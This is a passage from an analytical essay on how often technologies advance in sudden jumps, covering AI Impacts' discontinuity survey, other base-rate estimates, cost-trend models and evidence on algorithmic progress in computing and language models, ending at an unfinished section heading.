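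The first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than other explosives. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 including the cost of the whole project. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to match it about $5,600. These conventional prices cover only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb, so the comparison makes nuclear weapons look relatively more expensive than they were. Still, a technology can jump thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in one measure without a clear jump in a closely related one.

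Grace also distinguished this jump from a different nuclear analogy that Yudkowsky and others have used for AI, in which adding a little more uranium to a nuclear pile quickly turns it from almost inert to extremely reactive. The 7,000-year jump is not evidence for that analogy, because it was an improvement in weapons from one year to the next, not a change within a single pile.

The Atlantic speed record jumped for a different reason. Aircraft had been improving in small steps since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, so sixteen years of progress entered it at once. By then, aircraft were four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aircraft had been able to cross the ocean at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships.

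Intercontinental missiles had to pass a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it can reach a distant target only by travelling very fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at the most efficient angle covers a distance R when its horizontal speed is

√(gR/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this gives about 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record for weapons had averaged 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic would have been more than 20 times as fast. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the speed of the first one, the Soviet R-7, is about 10,000 knots. Grace points out that someone who was following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

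Both jumps came from gradual improvements that passed a threshold. This is the weak point in Hanson's inference that small innovations lead to small jumps. The two telegraph cables also fit this pattern, since telegraphs worked on land before anyone laid a cable across an ocean.

Unusual spending or demand explains other jumps. The *Great Eastern* was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat, mostly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was worth building. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, its first American venture brought in $120,000 of the $700,000 its owners had expected. The ship never filled its holds, and after years of losses a new owner used it to lay the second telegraph cable. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

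The Paris Gun fired shells about 42 kilometres into the air to reach Paris from 75 miles away. (Grace puts the previous altitude record at around one mile, but the survey's calculation uses 17 kilometres.) The shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Engineers might have been able to build such a gun earlier but had no reason to. A jump of this kind is better evidence of what somebody was willing to pay for than of a sudden advance in knowledge.

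The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the longest bridge span, from 1,850 to 3,501 feet. Demand and a new theory probably both contributed. The crossing between New York and New Jersey was unusually valuable, and the theory allowed the engineers to use a much thinner deck than other long bridges had.

For superconductors, the jump was the start of a faster trend. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1986, the record for this temperature rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Physicists had understood the main theory to rule out superconductors much above 30 kelvin. The ceramic that reached 35 kelvin in 1986 was only 26 years ahead of the earlier trend, and Grace did not consider it a robust jump. A related ceramic reached about 93 kelvin in 1987, and others reached about 125 by 1988. The average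 rate of progress increased from about 0.4 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

The Pyramid of Djoser also began a period of rapid growth. Within about a century, five pyramids in succession raised the height record from 13 to 146.5 metres. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

### Jumps and changes in the rate of progress

Across the survey, jumps were linked to faster trends. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Those 14 were among the 20 trends that had a discontinuity. Of the 18 trends without one, at most one had a sharp change of rate. If the relationship is real, someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow.

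Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking, and the method could produce some of it artificially, because gaps in the data can make a faster trend look like a jump. Suppose a record rises by 1 unit a year until 2000, then steadily by 30 units a year. If the next known record dates from 2004, it will be 120 units higher instead of the 4 expected from the old trend, which counts as a discontinuity of 116 years.

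A sharp change in the rate of progress doesn't always create a large jump, though. Land speed records had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, then rose by 164 a year once jet-propelled cars arrived. No record was as much as ten years ahead of a single linear trend, because the burst happened so quickly. When the researchers divided the records into several shorter trends, they found four jumps, the largest being 25 years.

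### How often jumps occurred

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. Some of these trends overlap. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them, which measure the height of structures in slightly different ways, and the *Great Eastern* accounts for two. Nine of the 21 areas, or 43%, had such a jump, although three of the nine concern speed across the Atlantic.

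The average trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or one every thousand years. The researchers calculated this by averaging the yearly rates of all the trends, which gives short trends as much weight as long ones. For example, if one trend has one jump in 200 years (0.005 a year) and another has one in 5,000 years (0.0002 a year), the average rate is 0.0026 a year. Pooling the two trends gives two jumps in 5,200 years, or about 0.0004 a year. When the researchers pooled all years of all trends, they found a rate of about 0.0002 a year (0.02%). That figure seems to include jumps of every size, and early periods with very little data heavily influence it.

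Neither rate describes the industrial era well, because nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987. Better records after 1800 may explain part of this concentration. There is no clear sign that jumps have become more frequent since then. Nine events since 1900 caused robust jumps, including jumps of less than a century of progress, and seven of those events had happened by 1960.

Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed an average of 14% of each trend's total progress. In trends with at least one such jump, they made up 4.9% of new data points and 38% of the progress. Across all the trends, about 86% of progress on average came from other advances, even though the researchers had chosen the collection for its jumps. This supports Hanson's expectation that the biggest jumps would account for a small part of the total rise. However, in about a third of the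 trends, one or two jumps contributed a large share of the total progress.

People suggested most of the trends because they looked discontinuous, so the figures cannot be read as a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts says it aimed to learn how easy it is to find large jumps, and it treats the results as a loose upper bound on how common they are. But the survey may have missed jumps in some trends, because the researchers examined those trends only for short periods.

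How far the true share lies below 32% depends on how strongly people favoured trends with jumps when they made their suggestions. If 20% of all comparable trends contain a large robust jump, such trends would need to have been about twice as likely as others to enter the survey to produce the 32% figure. If 5% contain one, they would need to have been about nine times as likely. Both seem possible, and a survey of randomly selected trends would be needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

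Grace nevertheless concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". At first, many of the suggestions turned out not to be jumps, which she took as a sign that few existed. Later she and her colleagues received better suggestions and also came across jumps they had not been looking for. Her change of mind is reasonable evidence against the view that large jumps almost never happen, but it does not establish a rate, because she was comparing the results with her own earlier expectations.

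### Which measures jumped

The researchers sorted their measures by what each one described. A product feature is a desirable quality that is not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A technical feature is a physical quantity, such as the intensity of a light. A performance measure, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, is closer to the product's purpose.

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
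|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Product features had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. There were no large jumps in the six performance measures or in the three measures that came closest to measuring overall value, such as the real price of books and the cost of explosive power.

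AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers the explanation that people who care a lot about a measure search hard for ways to improve it and usually find plenty of small ones. Few people devote their careers to making an object go as high as possible, so the altitude record may stay far below what is feasible until someone has a reason to raise it. Nuclear weapons support this idea to some extent, since they greatly increased explosive power per weight but did not clearly improve on cost, which AI Impacts thinks people care about more.

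Atlantic travel provides a little more support. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity, of ten years, between 1841 and 1909, when shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner. It found four more after 1919, each of 19 to 25 years, when aircraft held the record and fewer people seem to have tried to break it. The change from ships to aircraft could also explain this difference.

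Six performance measures are too few to prove the pattern. If each were as likely to show a large jump as a technical feature (three in eight), there would be about a 6% chance that none of the six would show one. Performance is also harder to measure than size or speed, so the researchers could more easily have missed jumps in it. And people may be more likely to notice, and therefore suggest, jumps in visible features.

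The choice of measure can determine whether there was a jump at all. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A 140-character message still arrived far sooner than by ship, but Grace estimates that a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. A measure of how quickly people could send a long report across the ocean would therefore have shown no progress in 1858.

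### Sparse records and the choice of curve

Many of the jumps that the researchers did not consider robust come from periods with few records. Columbus crossed the Atlantic at about 3.3 knots on his first voyage and 5.8 on his second, which counts as a discontinuity of 1,465 years. AI Impacts attributes the increase to experience, chance and knowing where he was going. The second voyage counts three times among the 39 large jumps because it set speed records for passengers, messages and weapons. The data on book production are also sparse, with only one figure for every 50 or 100 years, so it is not surprising if some are a century ahead of the trend.

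Grace's judgements of robustness exclude most such cases, but they are hard to make consistently. Argon flash lamps in 1943 were about 45 times as bright as any earlier artificial light and 1,000 years ahead of the trend, yet she did not count them as robust. She did count the Pyramid of Djoser, although the trend before it depends on a structure 5 metres high from about 10,000 BC and one 13 metres high from about 4000 BC. Someone else could reasonably have decided either case differently. Grace said that closer checking might change the list of robust events by one or two, and that she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

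The choice of curve can change the results much more. The size of British warships grew faster and faster between 1637 and 1876, and the researchers normally treated the later growth as exponential. They then found 11 jumps in cargo capacity and, depending on the count, six or eight in weight. Together these make up about a fifth of all the discontinuities in the survey. But a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date, fits the same records well:

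tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3).

Here c and d are constants. With this formula, 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls linearly over time and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted size of a ship becomes infinite. All the warship jumps of more than ten years disappear. Measured by tonnage, the *Great Eastern* goes from 416 years early to 11. No ship of 1858 could have been more than 11 years early on this curve, because the curve passes every size by 1869.

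The hyperbola was wrong about the years after 1869, because it implied an infinitely large ship. But someone in 1857 could have drawn two quite different trends through the same ships, and been astonished by the *Great Eastern* or hardly surprised, depending on which they chose.

Similar doubts apply to most of the other large robust jumps. AI Impacts used a linear trend for seven of the ten. When a record has been rising, a new record always looks further ahead of a linear trend than of an exponential one through the same earlier points, because exponential growth adds more each year. Repeating the calculations with exponential trends gives much smaller jumps:

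- the George Washington Bridge falls from 132 years early to 54
- the Paris Gun falls from 227 to 60
- the superconductor falls from 140 to 33
- the first intercontinental missile falls from about 500 to 28
- the second telegraph cable falls from 1,335 to 12

The figure for the second cable is misleadingly low, because the exponential trend includes the huge leap from the first cable and so projects similar growth. The other four reductions are harder to dismiss. The first cable would still be about 200 years early, and the Atlantic flight would be 101 years early, which only just counts as large.

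If every trend is treated as exponential, five of the ten events are still at least a century early, or four if the trend for ships is hyperbolic instead. All ten are more than ten years early on any of these curves, so the evidence that technologies sometimes jump by decades is much firmer than the count of jumps by centuries. Only the Pyramid of Djoser and nuclear weapons are thousands of years ahead of both a linear and an exponential trend.

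## Other estimates of how often technologies jump

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 32% of the trends it surveyed, but it included most of them because somebody thought they had jumped. A fairer estimate needs a list of technologies compiled for another reason.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that includes aviation, transistors, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. The list's editors were probably not thinking about sudden jumps, so they had little reason to favour technologies that had them. Sempere had already encountered this selection problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an earlier set of case studies that included the *Great Eastern*.

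Those case studies also give another example of how the choice of curve changes the size of a jump. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 108 minutes, about 31 hours faster than the previous record for circling it. His time was one year early on a linear trend, but 27.5 years early on an exponential trend. The record had been falling by about six hours a year, so on the linear trend even a time of zero would have been at most a year and a half early.

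Sempere assessed the 50 technologies by reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and using his judgement rather than fitting curves. He thought 19 had had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the car, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA). Those 12 make up 24% of the list. Even if the list were a random sample and every judgement correct, the true share could easily be anywhere between about 14% and 37%.

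Sempere then estimated how many of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. He assumed that closer investigation would confirm a third of them as large and robust. That gives four out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. He suspected that the standard was too strict, because it excludes real jumps that are poorly documented, and he was surprised that AI Impacts had not counted the fall in book prices after the printing press. But he admitted that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many.

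Printing also shows the risk of judging quickly. In his notes, Sempere explained the jump by saying that printers first developed their methods for Chinese, a much harder script, and that these methods became far more efficient with the Latin alphabet. He repeated the story in a later comment on a *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, but added a note that it was probably wrong. In the same comment, he objected that his rate for big discontinuities was much higher than the 5% others in the conversation kept using.

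To get a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, close to AI Impacts' figure. But printing and aviation have histories going back millennia, and his list contains no big jump between 1450 and 1850. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. For the other 11, the average time to the first big jump was then 88 years, or about 1% a year. If nothing else is known about a technology, its yearly chance of a large robust jump is about 0.1%, which combines a 10% chance of ever having one with a 1% yearly rate if it does.

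The choice of 1750 as the starting year affects this result. For petroleum, aluminium, rockets, aviation and cars, the wait is the number of years between 1750 and the jump. Counting from 1800 instead would cut the average wait to 65 years and raise the rate to about 1.5%.

Sempere adjusted the figures upwards for AI, to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity and a rate of 2% a year if there is one. GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, influenced him, and he thought it might already have been a discontinuity. A reader replied that it had continued a known relationship between language models' size and performance. Sempere said that he had not made the adjustment in a principled way and that more thought might change it substantially. The 30% is therefore a personal forecast with much less historical support than the 10%.

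### What each survey counted

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts replied that the two surveys had measured different stages of the same search. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of promising candidates that proved to have a large robust jump. Sempere had roughly estimated the share of all technologies that would count as promising candidates.

Multiplying the two shares, 24% and 32%, gives about 8%. This agrees with Sempere's figure only because he assumed that a third of his big discontinuities would pass, which is close to 32%.

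Eight technologies appeared in both surveys. AI Impacts found discontinuities in three of them, all large and robust. Korzekwa excluded one of the eight, which Sempere had marked as only a possible, medium-sized jump, leaving three out of seven, or 43%. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to distinguish 43% from 32%.

Korzekwa also pointed out that some entries on the list are whole fields, such as robotics, while others are single products, such as condoms. If each specific technology has a 5% chance of a large jump, a field made up of ten independent technologies has about a 40% chance of at least one. The rate for a specific technology could therefore be well below the rate for entries on the list. He thought AI might be better compared with a broad field, in which case the higher rate would apply. But he thought many jumps within the field might not matter much. A jump in diagnosing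 cancer would worry him less than a jump in predicting geopolitics.

Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrower technologies. The percentages he reported correspond to big discontinuities in 5 of 21 broad technologies and 7 of 29 narrower ones, or 24% of each group. He suggested that a broad field has more places for a jump to happen, but that each jump moves the whole field less, much as Hanson argued about nations and firms. With so few cases, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

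### Long waits and sudden steps

In 2005, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis published a study of how performance improved over time in 14 individual technologies from four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, the study found a series of steps separated by periods of little improvement. Many managers had instead expected an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

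In lighting, one of their examples, gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge back in front. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and tested it against Moore's law and other established models.

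M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for jumps in a much larger dataset of about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They chose 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and tracked the best level each had reached. They defined "best" as the level that only the top 1% of a year's products exceeded, so that a single unusual product couldn't set the record. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance.

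Of the 63 episodes of advance, 49 (78%) lasted only one observed year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 33% if progress were even. Part of that difference comes from the method, because a period chosen for beginning with a large gain would have an unusually high first-year share even if yearly gains varied at random.

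Steps like these are not necessarily discontinuities. Suppose a component stays the same for four years, improves by 30% in the fifth, and keeps repeating this pattern. M'Hamdi and Jeong would count a substantial advance every fifth year, but AI Impacts would find no jump, because each step delivers only the five years of progress expected from the trend.

The steps were hard to predict, even with data on the market. M'Hamdi and Jeong extended their data to 204 capabilities and built a model to forecast advances from each capability's past record. Adding 20 measures of the market, such as competition between manufacturers, made the forecasts worse. When the larger model's estimated chance of an advance was 30% to 40%, one followed only 10% of the time. A rival watching the same catalogues would so have had little warning of the next step, though company insiders may have known much more.

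### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found much more regular progress. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, sources of energy, household goods and food. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

They modelled each one as a random walk with drift, in which

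log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock.

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount that differs each year. Shocks are permanent in this model. If the cost of solar panels unexpectedly drops by a fifth, the forecast is that it will keep falling at the usual rate from the new, lower level rather than return to the old trend.

To test the model, they pretended to be at a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost for each of the next 20 years, or for as many as the records covered. Repeating this for every possible date produced 6,391 forecasts. Milk, with 79 years of prices, accounts for about a fifth of them, but giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much.

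If the yearly shocks are independent, the model predicts that the average squared error will grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from a mistaken estimate of the drift, which does more harm the further ahead it is projected. With m = 5, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so a typical error is about nine times as large. The real errors grew at about this rate. They were larger than independent shocks would produce, however, and matched the model best when 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next. A surprisingly good year thus tended to precede another good one.

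Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster progress had larger shocks. The table shows the size of the shocks for five of the technologies in years of progress, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the yearly changes by the drift.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical shock, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 1.0 |
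| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.5 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | About 1 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | About 4 |

For most of the 53 technologies, a typical shock equals about a year of progress. If shocks follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, such a technology should almost never jump ahead by ten years of progress in a single year. Farmer and Lafond looked for heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme shocks than a bell curve implies, and found little evidence of them. They did see several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

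Small shocks can still add up, leaving a technology well ahead of its projected course without any single large jump. With their figures for solar panels, the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast is equivalent to a factor of two in cost, or about seven years of progress.

### Why one method finds steps and the other finds trends

The two sets of results are partly compatible, because a random walk can contain steps. If a step of fixed size arrives at random once every k years on average, the standard deviation of the yearly changes is √(k − 1) times their average. Steps every two years would produce a ratio of one, which is about the ratio in the cost data. Steps every 20 years, like the one in gas-discharge lighting, would produce a ratio above four. Over several decades, steps every two or three years look like a smooth trend.

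Costs also seem to change more smoothly than single measures of performance. The cost of a solar panel depends on many things, such as silicon, glass, labour and factory size, so a large change in one of them changes the total only a little. By contrast, the brightness of a lamp may depend on one component. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) describes a model in which a few components can become bottlenecks, and the number of bottlenecks determines whether progress is steady or consists of long pauses with occasional large changes. For example, if designers cannot improve anything else in a product until they improve its battery, the product will tend to stay the same for a long time and then improve a lot at once.

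The distinction between cost and performance doesn't fully explain the difference, though. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which the performance of individual technologies also improves exponentially over the long term. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) argues that nobody has shown a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance, since missing data can make rapid progress look like a leap. This doubt is reasonable for fast-moving fields with sparse records, but it does not apply well to the first nuclear weapons, because no missing record of chemical explosives could fill a gap of several thousandfold.

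Farmer and Lafond's selection of data favours smooth trends, just as AI Impacts' selection favours jumps. They kept a technology only if its average progress was large compared with its yearly variation. A technology whose cost fell in one year and stayed constant in all the others would fail this test, however large the fall, because its test statistic would equal 1. The 13 technologies that failed include crude oil, corn and nuclear power, so the rule may not have removed any real leaps, but it would have removed the most extreme ones had there been any in the data.

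The small amount of data is a more important limit. The 53 records cover about 1,000 years in total. At AI Impacts' average rate of one large robust discontinuity every thousand years, they should contain about one. The cost data are good evidence that jumps are rare in the ordinary development of established products, and that forecasters can usually ignore such jumps. But the data are too few to determine whether a jump equal to a century of progress happens once in a thousand years or once in ten thousand.

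### Early versions of new technologies

A jump in a technology gives its owner little power if the first version barely works. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reported that first versions are almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first equipment for purifying penicillin produced too little to save its first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Inventors racing to make something work at all usually sacrifice everything else that would make it useful.

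Improvement then tends to come quickly. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. At the faster rate, a team two years ahead would have a light 16 times as intense as its rival's. Competitors may therefore get some warning from a poor first version but have little time to catch up. Korzekwa noted that computer hardware is a counterexample, because it improved smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology.

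The nuclear weapon is the clearest exception to the rule about first versions. Korzekwa's explanation is that its builders needed a usable bomb quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. A reader objected that physics alone explained it, since a weapon needs a minimum amount of material to explode at all. Korzekwa answered that the laser had at least as great a physical advantage over other lights, yet the first one was not very useful, because its inventors could cheaply build a poor one and improve it later. He concluded that the first version of an important AI capability would probably be poor too, unless something like a multi-billion-dollar government project developed it.

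Korzekwa presented these patterns as impressions. Most of his cases came from AI Impacts' search for discontinuities, and he gave a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four main claims was mostly wrong.

### Whether rivals have time to react

A reader of Sempere's survey rejected the question of continuity. The reader argued that with enough archives, hindsight and variables, somebody can always find a measure that rose smoothly, and that a few specialists who watched it rise may not have known what it would lead to. The reader thought it better to ask whether a change came too fast for other large groups to respond. European ships, for example, grew gradually, but this didn't help the Aztecs respond to them.

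Sempere replied that he had not searched for ways to make progress look smooth. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a big discontinuity because the process was so fast. It also passed the reader's test, since German submarines became much less effective once their enemies had radar. He also counted aviation as a discontinuity, although the Wright brothers tried several designs. He added that the true share would be higher than 24% if he had wrongly explained away some jumps.

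The reply is a good defence against the charge of hiding jumps, but 24% is a lower limit only if he did not also count too many, which he had admitted was possible. He also did not estimate how long rivals had to respond in each of the 12 cases. His list rates petroleum's growth after 1850 the same as wartime radar, although whale hunters and candle makers presumably had much longer to adapt than German submarine crews.

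## The size of advances in computing and AI

Most of the technologies in these surveys are physical. Software might advance in larger jumps, because one idea can make a program thousands of times faster without requiring a new factory. If so, Hanson's second premise, that AI research resembles other fields, would be doubtful. One way to check is to look at records of how algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs follow) have improved.

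### Progress in algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records for game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and optimisation, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (the search for true and false values that make a logical formula true). In many of these areas, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware did. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years.

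Average progress was smooth, but gains on individual problems were very uneven. Grace compared the best times for 189 satisfiability problems that appeared in two consecutive contests, two years apart. On average, the later time was 35% shorter. But the ratio of the later time to the earlier one was spread almost evenly between zero and one, apart from a few problems that took longer. If the spread were exactly even, half of the problems would be solved at least twice as fast, a tenth at least ten times as fast, and a hundredth at least 100 times as fast, which is a Pareto distribution of speed gains with a tail index of 1. Some of the unevenness is probably chance, since solution times are noisy.

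Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that are improving quickly, so her estimates of how fast algorithms improve are likely to be optimistic. AI Impacts also notes that nobody has updated her findings for developments since 2013 and that machine learning has sped up.

By contrast, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) found that hardware improved smoothly but algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements". Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one mathematical problem, such as sorting a list. Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

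The size of such an improvement depends on the size of the problem. If an old method needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs n × log₂ n, the new method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items, 50,000 times as fast for a million and 33 million times as fast for a billion. In the study, the median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items and 28% a year for problems with a billion.

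The improvements Sherry and Thompson found are large partly because of how they defined an improvement. They counted a new algorithm only if it reduced how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A change that made an algorithm three times as fast at every size would not count. Some of the changes that do count have had no practical effect, including a famous 1990 method for multiplying matrices that is too slow to use at any realistic size.

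Both results can be true because a chess program or an optimisation package combines many algorithms, so a leap in one of them raises overall performance only modestly, as in Hanson's comparison of firms with nations. People disagree about whether a learning system is a similar combination. If one general method accounts for most of its performance, it should improve more like a single family of algorithms.

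### Where the gains in language models came from

By one earlier estimate, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern model, replaced its features with older versions and measured how much more computation it then needed. The features they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Other papers' estimates for untested features added a further gain of less than tenfold.

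They then compared whole designs at several sizes. If an old method needs C calculations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f(C), the gain from the new method is f(C). For most innovations f was about the same at every size. For the transformer, f grew as training runs got bigger, because the design the transformer replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), benefited less from extra computation.

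The table gives the gains they extrapolated for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the budget they used to represent 2023. In the last column, equal percentage gains count as equal progress.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they measured | 2.6 times | 12% |

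These multiply to about 3,360. (The abstract gives a higher total of 6,930, but the shares are similar.) With about a million times less computation, the total gain could be only 20-fold. On these figures, the gain slightly more than doubles each time computation increases tenfold.

One new design accounts for 72% of the gain in efficiency in language models, whereas in oil refining, improvements to existing processes accounted for 72% of the fall in labour, measured in the same way. This is the best evidence so far that AI progress has been lumpier than progress in other industries, and it fits the rise in citation inequality in computer science after 2017.

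A method whose advantage grows with scale delivers most of its benefit later, as developers build larger models, so a large total gain from it is not evidence of an equally large jump. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern models trained with ever more computation would gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs without any new ideas, but would show no improvement relative to ordinary transformers. A very large innovation can thus produce years of steady progress, as Hanson expects of big ideas, although here the gain comes from more computation rather than many small insights.

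Even if the transformer's whole 352-fold gain had arrived in one day, it would not have been a large discontinuity. The gain equals about eight years of progress at the average rate for 2012 to 2023, or about 29 years at the rate without the transformer's contribution.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at small scale and extrapolated the curves by several powers of ten, so a small error in the slope would change the estimates greatly. Researchers have also spent much more effort learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might close part of the gap.

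Dividing the credit is hard here too. When the researchers reversed four of the transformer's later improvements one at a time, the separate losses implied a combined gain of 3.43 times, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. Their explanation is that reversing one improvement at a time exaggerates its contribution, just as a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

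### Replies and later work

In an earlier version of the analysis, two changes accounted for 91% of progress. Commenters discussing *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* drew opposite conclusions from this. One thought it made an intelligence explosion from better software alone unlikely, or at least slow, because little else had helped much. Another replied that if two changes had produced nearly all the progress, nobody could know what effect a third would have.

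The second commenter is right about the uncertainty. Two events in 11 years suggest a rate of about one every five or six years, which would give a 60% chance of another in the next five. But with only two events, the data are compatible with a chance between about 10% and 96%, and they are even weaker evidence of how large a third change would be.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts most of the analysis and discusses why researchers did not correct the balance between model size and training text until 2022. One likely reason is that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge. The post also gives somewhat higher estimates for small innovations. It puts the gain from "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model for each word, at perhaps three times instead of two, and allows another factor of two for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

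*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the 2.6-fold gain from small innovations, which does not depend on scale, into a rate of about 9% a year. By contrast, the usual estimate for all algorithmic progress is that the required computation halves every 8.4 months. A developer who could not increase its computation might therefore progress much more slowly than the usual estimate implies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also list the historical dependence on growing computation among the reasons to doubt that AI progress could accelerate by itself. But this dependence may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on, since they had good reason to develop methods that used more computation while it was growing quickly.

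Scale also affects who can make a large discovery. If a method looks unremarkable in a small experiment, a small team may never learn that it has found something important. This makes it less likely that a secretive group could overtake everyone through an insight alone. It is less reassuring about the largest developers, which can run the big experiments and gain the most from the results.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the best models improved mainly because developers used more computation, with modest contributions from shared or private techniques. Below the frontier, technique mattered far more, and the computation needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This seems to conflict with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, but the two studies measured different things. Gundlach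 and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, and their method leaves out later training that makes a model more useful without improving its predictions.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the main track limits entries to about 124 million active parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so its records show progress at a fixed model size. By May 2025, 21 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 3, an average reduction of roughly an eighth per record. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A separate METR note (2026) graded the ideas behind the records and found that none of the four records set by AI agents used a deep idea, though recent human records were similar.

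The speedrun looks much like Hanson's description of innovation, with many people adding small improvements to a shared design. But all its entries are small models, so it would not reveal a method whose advantage, like the transformer's, appears mostly at large scale.

### Chess and image recognition

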